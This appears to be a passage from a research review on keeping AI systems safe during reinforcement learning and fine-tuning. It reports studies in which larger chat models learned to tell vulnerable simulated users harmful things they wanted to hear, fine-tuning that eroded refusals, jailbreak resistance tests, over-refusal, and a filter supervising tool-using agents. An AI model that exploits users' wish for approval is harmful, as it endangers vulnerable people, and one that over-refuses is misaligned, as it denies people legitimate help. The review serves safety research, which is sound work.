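Size had the opposite effect in the other two environments. The next table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, across the 11 models. A positive value in the first row means larger models exploited gameable users more. In the other two rows, a negative value means models with safer benchmark scores exploited these users less.

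| Measured before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

Eleven models is a small sample, and the Political QA result is the least secure because removing a single model could lower the correlation with size to 0.12. The reversal between the two advice environments is much more robust.

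Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the cause by changing Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The correlation approached that of Therapy Talk only after they also added explicit notes on the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in tone. They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to a clear warning, but are also better at detecting that a user wants approval and at exploiting it.

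### What safety training contributed

The effect of model size changes direction across these environments. Eshuijs and colleagues examined safety training separately only in Therapy Talk, where they compared two 7-billion-parameter chat models with their pretrained versions. The pretrained versions developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while the 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. Safety training appears to have protected the models in this environment, but Eshuijs and colleagues did not make the same comparison in the two environments where larger models did worse.

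Even this comparison cannot isolate safety training as the cause. The developers of a released chat model have also trained it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and take on a role, with different data and over many updates. A pretrained model may encourage drinking because it wasn't trained to refuse, or because it can't infer what an instruction to act as a therapist implies. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two models identically except for the safety examples. The same problem affects any study that compares a developer's released checkpoints, since several things change between stages.

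Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to how GRPO collects data. GRPO can reinforce only answers the model itself produces, so an answer that safety training has made very rare is unlikely to be rewarded. With five answers per prompt and 300 prompts from gameable users, a harmful reply with a 1% chance per answer would appear for about 15 prompts, while one with a 0.01% chance would probably not appear at all. A KL penalty gives similar protection against actions the reference policy almost never takes, but the protection here comes from sampling, so it would disappear if the model trained on answers from another source.

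### Why initial behaviour was a poor guide

Testing a checkpoint before training may not reveal that it is vulnerable. The Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a gap of zero. The two larger models stayed relatively safe throughout. The 4B model did so for the first half of training, but its gap then rose sharply and ended above those of the two smallest models.

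Eshuijs and colleagues also generated 100 answers from every untrained model in each environment. Larger models tended to have slightly smaller initial gaps in all three environments, although none of these correlations was statistically significant. Nothing in these initial results suggested the reversal that training would produce. This evidence is indirect because it relates the initial gap to model size, not to the same model's final gap.

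Small samples may be part of the reason. A reply with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 answers, yet it would occur often enough in training to earn a reward. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tried a finer test, which compared the probabilities each untrained model assigned to harmful and safe answers. Within each family, more capable models generally gave harmful answers a lower probability relative to safe ones. This was true even in the environments where larger models went on to do more harm, so the finer test also failed to predict harm.

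### Whether the two studies conflict

The mid-training study found that a safer starting checkpoint led to a safer final model, while the second study found that safe initial behaviour did not guarantee a safe final model. These results are compatible because the experiments used different rewards and measured different behaviours.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a reward that did not depend on harm, then tested whether it still refused harmful requests. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and that encouragement was what the study measured. Resistance to jailbreaks was practically uncorrelated with later exploitation in every environment. A checkpoint could therefore keep its low attack success rate throughout training and still learn to tell insecure people what they want to hear.

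When the three researchers rated 150 answers themselves, the judge that scored encouragement ranked the answers about as consistently as a person would, but it rated the advice as less harmful than the researchers did. The reward also came from a simulated user. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking models by how much they exploit users than for estimating how much harm any of them would do.

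Training the mid-trained Qwen3 models in Action Advice would connect the two lines of work. Their habit of considering consequences might make harmful encouragement too rare to be rewarded, but it might equally help them work out what the user wants to hear, as greater capability seems to have done for the larger chat models.

### Constraining the first updates

Besides starting from a safe checkpoint, developers can restrict how later training changes it. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested whether such a restriction matters most at the beginning of training. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

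Their method relies on an earlier discovery about how chat models refuse. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each layer, researchers can compute

refusal direction = average hidden state for harmful requests − average hidden state for harmless requests

and rescale the result to a length of 1. Pushing the hidden state along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing the direction makes it comply.

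Du and colleagues repeatedly recomputed the refusal direction during training and measured its angle to the original. In all three models they tested, it drifted steadily away, most sharply in the first epoch, or pass through the data. They suggest that the model's errors are largest then and therefore cause the largest updates.

To limit the drift, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + weight × total change in position along the refusal direction

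The change is measured from the initial model, separately for each layer and each token of the example answers. If a hidden state moves from 2.0 to 1.4 along the direction during training, it adds 0.6 to the total. The model can still change freely in every other direction, so this is a much narrower restriction than a KL penalty on all its outputs.

A strong penalty throughout training kept the models safer but made them worse at the task. Du and colleagues therefore applied a strong penalty, with a weight of 1 or 2, only during a warm-up. For comparison, they trained other models with a light penalty, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, throughout.

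The training data consisted of 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary conversations. The table shows attack success rates as percentages. An attack counts as failed if the answer contains a phrase from a list of typical harmless replies. This test is cruder than the judge used in the mid-training study.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
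| No penalty | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty in the warm-up only | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong penalty in the warm-up, with 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data severely damaged safety when nothing restrained the updates. The early penalty prevented much of this damage without clearly hurting accuracy on the reasoning problems, which stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. But the penalty alone left all three models well above their initial rates. Adding 1,000 safety examples closed most of the remaining gap. On LLaMA2, using those examples without the penalty left the rate at 35.3%, so the two measures worked better together than either did alone.

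The method also helped against deliberate sabotage. When the training data included 100 examples of harmful compliance, LLaMA2's attack success rate was 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 39.8% with the early penalty and 15.2% with both the penalty and safety examples.

Du and colleagues then tested whether a light penalty should remain after the warm-up. The effects were small and inconsistent. With a weight of 0.001, LLaMA2's rate fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, while LLaMA3's rose from 37.9% to 40.6% and Qwen2's barely moved. A weight of 0.01 lowered all three rates, but by at most about three percentage points. They decided the penalty was not worth the extra computation.

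These results support strong early constraints, but they don't fully separate the effect of timing from that of strength. The warm-up penalty was about ten times as strong as the one applied throughout training, so its advantage could come from either. Testing a strong penalty only late in training would have helped distinguish them. The warm-up was also long, with the two LLaMA models needing about four epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. All three then trained for ten epochs without the penalty, so the "early" phase was more than half of Qwen2's training.

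An early constraint may not be enough in reinforcement learning, for two reasons. First, updates in supervised fine-tuning shrink as the model's errors do, but GRPO's need not, because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. A rare but well-rewarded answer can therefore have a strong influence at any time. Second, the 4B model in Therapy Talk showed harmful behaviour only in the second half of training, when a warm-up constraint might already have ended.

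A constraint whose strength depended on measured risk rather than a fixed schedule could still respond to such a late change. But it would have to measure the right risk. A monitor based on jailbreak prompts might have detected nothing while the 4B model learned to encourage vulnerable users. And if the constraint tightened only after the harm became measurable, it would act too late to stop the first harmful updates, as the weighted-cost method does.

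## Using an intrinsic reward and a safe start together

A safe initial policy limits what an agent may try, but an agent that only repeats safe behaviour learns little about what else is safe. An intrinsic reward can lead the agent to informative places that may be dangerous. Several methods therefore use the safe initial policy to set limits on what the agent does and the intrinsic reward to guide its choices within those limits.

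The robot on the straight track shows how the two work together. Its danger reading is 0.2 at the start, the limit is 0.5, and the reading changes by at most 0.1 per metre, so it may drive up to 3 metres either way. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 1 metre to the left and a reward of 10 lies 5 metres to the right. If the robot follows only the task reward within its safe region, it collects the small reward every time. It never takes a measurement on the right, so its safe region never expands to include the large reward.

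Suppose the robot also earns a bonus for visiting positions where the danger is uncertain. Uncertainty grows with distance from the last measurement, so within the safe region the bonus is highest at the two edges. If the robot drives to the right-hand edge and measures 0.3, the next 2 metres are safe as well, and it can reach the large reward. Without the safe region, the robot would drive to the far end of the track for the same bonus. If the far end is 20 metres away, the danger there could be as high as 2.2.

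### How ActSafe widens the safe set

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply this idea to policies, in an environment whose rules of movement the agent has to learn. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The designers supply a safe seed, a set of one or more policies whose expected cost is within the limit. It could come from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.
2. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state. For each state and action, the model also gives σ, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is for lack of data.
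3. Any rules of movement that stay within a set multiple of σ of the prediction count as plausible. The agent estimates a policy's cost as the highest expected cost under any plausible rules.
4. From the policies it can show to be safe, the agent runs the one that should pass through the most uncertain states and actions. The only reward in this phase is r_int = ‖σ(s, a)‖.
5. The new data reduce σ, which lowers the worst-case cost estimates and lets more policies into the safe set.
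6. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to the task reward but still chooses only policies that it can show to be safe.

The agent is therefore pessimistic about cost. It is optimistic about information, because in step 4 it also assumes whichever plausible rules would lead it through the most uncertainty. It starts with the intrinsic reward, whereas the curriculum that Freitag and colleagues used began with the task reward.

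The algorithm adds a policy to the safe set if it is close enough to one already there. To check this, the algorithm takes the known policy's worst-case cost and adds an upper bound on how much the change in actions could raise that cost. The total must not exceed the limit.

Suppose the cost limit is 0.10 and the only known policy has a true cost of 0.04. At first the agent knows little, so its worst-case estimate of that cost is 0.09, and a new policy may add at most 0.01. After several informative episodes the estimate falls to 0.05, so a new policy may add up to 0.05. The known policy's true cost is still 0.04, but the agent can now rule out most of the higher costs it had to allow for at first.

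### What the theorem guarantees

As and colleagues prove that, under the idealised algorithm, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. They also prove that, after enough exploration, the agent can find a policy whose return is within ε of the best return among policies reachable from the safe seed in a given number of expansions. This comparison excludes any better policy on the far side of a dangerous region.

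The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The seed contains at least one policy that really is safe.
- A small change in state or action has only a limited effect on cost and on what happens next.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The designers know how irregular the rules of movement can be, which allows them to set the multiple of σ so that the true rules almost certainly stay among the plausible ones.

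If the last assumption is wrong, the guarantee can fail without warning. This could happen with the robot on the track if danger rose faster than the designer assumed.

The required amount of exploration can also be very large. By the theorem's formula, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by at least 4, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by at least 64. The guarantee covers only *expected* cost, so individual episodes may still exceed the limit.

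### The pendulum and cart-pole tests

The experiments closest to the theory used two small simulated machines, a pendulum and a cart-pole. An agent explored for ten episodes and then had to swing a pole upright using the model it had learned. For the pendulum, any rotation above a certain speed had a cost, and the cost limit was zero. For the cart-pole, there was a cost when the cart moved too far from the centre.

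The agents modelled movement with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration. A second version, which estimated cost from only the most likely prediction, broke the safety limits, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no cost limit. An agent that explores from a safe start can evidently still become unsafe if it ignores its model's uncertainty.

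Caution lowered ActSafe's final return below that of both unsafe methods. The result also doesn't fully demonstrate the theorem, because As and colleagues used approximations to make the calculation practical. They replaced the strict limit with a large penalty for exceeding it, and estimated the worst case from a sample of simulated futures.

### A warm-up without a limit

Gaussian processes become impractical with large amounts of data, so As and colleagues used a group of neural networks for tasks with camera images. The networks' disagreement about the next state served as σ, and the algorithm added a multiple of it to the predicted cost. In theory a suitable multiple makes the estimate pessimistic enough, but in these experiments the researchers set the multiple by hand.

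An untrained group of networks cannot predict which policies are safe, so As and colleagues started every agent with a 200,000-step warm-up in which it collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, they required the agent to keep its expected cost per episode below 25.

With the Point robot, a simple simulated vehicle, ActSafe exceeded the limit far less than competing methods given the same warm-up. LAMBDA, an earlier method that also plans with a learned model, had a slightly higher return than ActSafe but was much less safe. With a four-legged robot, ActSafe stayed safe after the warm-up, and its return was moderately lower than LAMBDA's.

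In the theorem, the safe seed exists before the agent's first action. In the camera tasks, the agent gains the equivalent knowledge during a warm-up of up to 200 full-length episodes in which nothing enforces the limit. These tests can therefore support a claim of safety only after the warm-up, not throughout learning.

According to As and colleagues, the warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data and could take place under supervision. That is reasonable for a small robot in a padded room, but not if one early mistake could destroy the machine, because a small share of the data can still account for a large share of the harm. A fair count of violations would include those in the warm-up, just as a fair count of SafeExplorer's falls would include the ones used to train its recovery policy.

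Another experiment replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a simulator. The agent then moved to a "real" environment, also simulated, with different motor gearing and floor damping. The full method adapted safely, but versions without pessimism or without the optimiser that enforces the limit did not always do so, even though they had trained in the same simulator. This supports using a simulator for the safe start, provided the agent allows for the difference between the simulator and the real world.

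### Which part does the work

As and colleagues removed several parts of the method in separate tests. OPAX serves as the version without a cost limit.

| Part removed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism about cost | Pendulum and cart-pole | The agent incurred costs while exploring |
| Intrinsic reward | Four tasks with sparse task rewards | Much lower return |
| Optimiser that keeps each update within the limit | Camera task, same warm-up | More unsafe episodes |
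| Cost limit | Cart-pole with a sparse reward | The agent broke the limit and needed more exploration |

The second row is the clearest evidence that the intrinsic reward helps. In three of those tasks, the robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, with little or no reward for getting closer. A greedy agent, which pursued only the task reward while collecting data, did far worse than ActSafe. ActSafe violated the limit once across the three tasks.

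In the fourth task, a cart-pole earned a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. For this task, As and colleagues also tried an ordinary mixture, which added the uncertainty bonus to the task reward. The mixture found a useful policy, while the greedy agent and one that explored with random actions did not. ActSafe performed better than the mixture. This favours separate phases over mixing, but one task is weak evidence, and a different mixing weight might have changed the result.

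The last row is less expected. ActSafe had learned enough to solve the cart-pole task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that OPAX could also explore the unsafe part of the environment, so it spent less time where the reward was. A safety limit can therefore speed up exploration when the reward lies inside the safe region, but it would presumably slow the agent down if the reward lay outside the initial safe region.

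None of these tests removed the safe start. The idealised algorithm needs one, because otherwise it would have no policy to choose from, but the practical version could run without it. Researchers could vary the warm-up from zero to 200,000 steps, run each length with and without the intrinsic reward, and count violations from the first step. This would show whether a safer start reduces the harm done by exploration, and whether exploration is still worthwhile when the start is already good.

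### A cautious policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that ActSafe can perform badly during its first phase because the agent ignores the task. The paper proposes SOOPER, which starts with a conservative policy and keeps it available throughout training. This policy may be poor at the task, but it has to meet the cost limit under every set of rules that the designers initially consider plausible.

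At each step, the learner proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took that action and then switched to the conservative policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it switches to the conservative policy.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 12. An action with an estimated further cost of 10 is allowed, since the total would be 22. An action with an estimate of 14 would bring the total to 26, so the conservative policy acts instead. The agent can still try actions that the conservative policy never would, as long as the estimated total stays within the limit if the conservative policy takes over afterwards.

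The learner trains inside its own model of the world, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the conservative fallback policy would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the return that policy would get from there. If the estimate is 3, the learner has an incentive to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely get 5 itself, and to hand over control when it can get only 2. An intrinsic reward for model uncertainty encourages exploration during this training.

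Wendl and colleagues prove that, under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, every episode meets the limit with high probability. They also bound the total return lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy found after exploration. They report that SOOPER was substantially safer and performed substantially better than competing methods in simulated tests that began with policies from offline data or from a simulator. They also tested it on a real robot. Because every method in these tests began with such a policy, the results show what the algorithm adds to that policy but not how much the policy itself contributes.

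### Exploration as a constraint

SOOPER still needs a suitable weight on its exploration bonus. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a poorly chosen weight can make an agent explore for too long or stop too soon. Their method, SBSRL, removes the bonus from the reward. The agent maximises task return under two constraints, one on cost and one that requires each trajectory to pass through enough uncertainty to be informative.

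The second constraint has no effect if the policy with the best task return is already informative enough. Otherwise, the agent gives up just enough task return to meet the constraint. The constraint therefore acts like a mixing weight that rises from zero only when the agent needs to explore. EIPO, described earlier, also tunes exploration through a constraint, but its constraint protects task return while the agent maximises the mixed reward.

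SBSRL also handles pessimism differently. It draws a sample of possible rules of movement and requires the policy to be safe under each one, instead of searching for the worst plausible rules. If the sample includes one close to the truth, a policy that is safe under all of them is at least nearly safe in reality, and a small margin covers the difference.

The difficulty is the number of samples needed. If each sample has a probability q of being close enough, 95% confidence requires log 0.05 / log(1 − q) samples. With q = 0.08, the number is 36. But every variable in the state has to match. If q is 0.08 for one variable, it is only about 0.00004 for four, and the number rises to about 73,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large and say that far fewer samples are enough in practice. Much of the assurance for the practical method therefore comes from experiments,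 in which the team reports safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on a real robot.

This method also needs a safe start, and its assumption is stricter than ActSafe's. At least one policy must stay below the limit by some margin under *every* initially plausible set of rules. Vignola and colleagues add that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. These methods differ in whether they treat exploration as a separate phase, a bonus or a constraint, but they all need a safe start.

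### Confidence as a safety reward

In language models, the safe start can also determine what the intrinsic reward encourages. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a confidence reward, without safety labels, to train chat models to resist jailbreaks. This reward, the negative of the model's average uncertainty about the next token, is one of the signals that caused collapse in the maths and programming studies.

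The method relies on the models being less uncertain when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply. Llama-3.1-8B had an average uncertainty of 0.48 when it refused and 1.16 when it complied. Shen and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction in the other three models they examined. They attribute this pattern to earlier safety training, in which a model repeatedly produces a few forms of refusal.

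If two of four sampled answers are refusals with an uncertainty of 0.48 and the other two comply with an uncertainty of 1.16, GRPO gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The update makes refusal more likely, although no one has labelled any answer as safe. However, the reported gaps imply that a harmful answer would have lower uncertainty than a safe one in about 24% of random pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and about 34% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

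Shen and colleagues trained each model for 30 updates on about 15,000 prompts and tested it against 20 kinds of jailbreak. The share of attacks that failed rose from 83–96%, depending on the model, to 99–100%. Attacks that adapted to the trained model were harder to resist. One of these, a random search for effective wording, failed only 71–89% of the time against the two Qwen models.

They also changed the reward while keeping the same starting models:

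| Reward | Attacks that failed, Llama-3.1-8B, % | Attacks that failed, Qwen2.5-3B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Confidence | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Random | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Uncertainty | 72.1 | 76.3 |

Random rewards had almost no effect, unlike in the programming study, so the improvement here depends on what the reward measures.

The weight τ of the KL penalty also affected both safety and general ability. With a τ of 0.0001, 99.7% of attacks failed, but the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks dropped by 5.6 points and the programming score by 3.7. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse too readily. With a τ of 0.001 or 0.005, general ability stayed at least as high as before training, and 99.1% and 98.3% of attacks failed, respectively. At 0.01, the penalty kept the model so close to its initial policy that only 93.6% of attacks failed.

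In earlier examples, a stronger KL penalty protected safety. Here it protects general ability but limits how much safety improves. Whether the penalty protects safety or general ability depends on what the reward trains the model to change.

Longer training had a similar effect to a weak penalty. Beyond 30 updates, the models gained little safety and became more likely to refuse harmless questions, and their maths scores eventually fell. Such a short run gives little evidence about whether the method avoids the collapse seen in longer training with confidence rewards.

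These experiments separate the effect of the reward from that of the penalty, but they don't isolate the effect of the safe start, because all four models had already learned to refuse. Under Shen and colleagues' explanation, the safe start should be essential, because a model that was more confident when it complied would receive a higher reward for complying, and the same training would make it less safe. Running the method on the pretrained versions of these models would test this directly.

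### A safe start for a tool filter

In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supervise agents, which are other language models that use tools. The agents connect to email, databases and other software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. SafeMCP runs on the server that offers the tools. It predicts the result of each requested action, blocks the action if that result would be unsafe, and removes tools that could cause harm at the next step.

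The model's training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict how actions change the environment and which later steps would be unsafe. In the second, which Wang and colleagues call safe policy initialisation, it learns from 2,000 worked examples to label a state as safe, critical or unsafe and to list the tools to remove. A critical state is still safe, but at least one available action could lead to serious harm. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

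The reward in that stage has one part for the correct safety label and another for the list of removed tools, along with a small check on format. The second part falls when the model leaves a dangerous tool available or removes a harmless one, so it covers both safety and usefulness. It also gives partial credit, whereas under an exact-match reward, a model that missed one dangerous tool would score no better than one that missed them all.

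SafeMCP's reward is not intrinsic by the definition used here, because it comes from known labels. The model also learns from recorded and simulated cases, where a mistake harms no one. SafeMCP is therefore evidence about combining a prepared start with a mixed reward, but only indirect evidence about combining a prepared start with a reward for novelty or confidence.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the training and tested each version with GPT-4o-mini as the supervised agent. AgentHarm contains harmful and harmless tasks and scores how much of each task the agent completes. ToolEmu contains ordinary tasks in which an agent can accidentally cause damage.

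| Version of SafeMCP | AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | ToolEmu, safety | ToolEmu, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter at all | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Without learning to predict the environment | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| With an exact-match reward for tools | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
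| Full training | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

The first two stages lowered the harmful score from 0.59 to 0.36, more than half of the total reduction. Reinforcement learning produced the rest and made the filter more useful on ToolEmu. The exact-match reward was just as effective against harmful tasks, but the agent completed fewer harmless ones with it. Partial credit therefore seems to help mainly by preventing excessive caution.

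Wang and colleagues call the safe initialisation essential for telling critical states from unsafe ones, but they don't test this claim, because every version in their ablations includes that stage. Without a run that goes straight from environment prediction to reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether the 2,000 examples make the final filter safer or mainly teach it the required format sooner.
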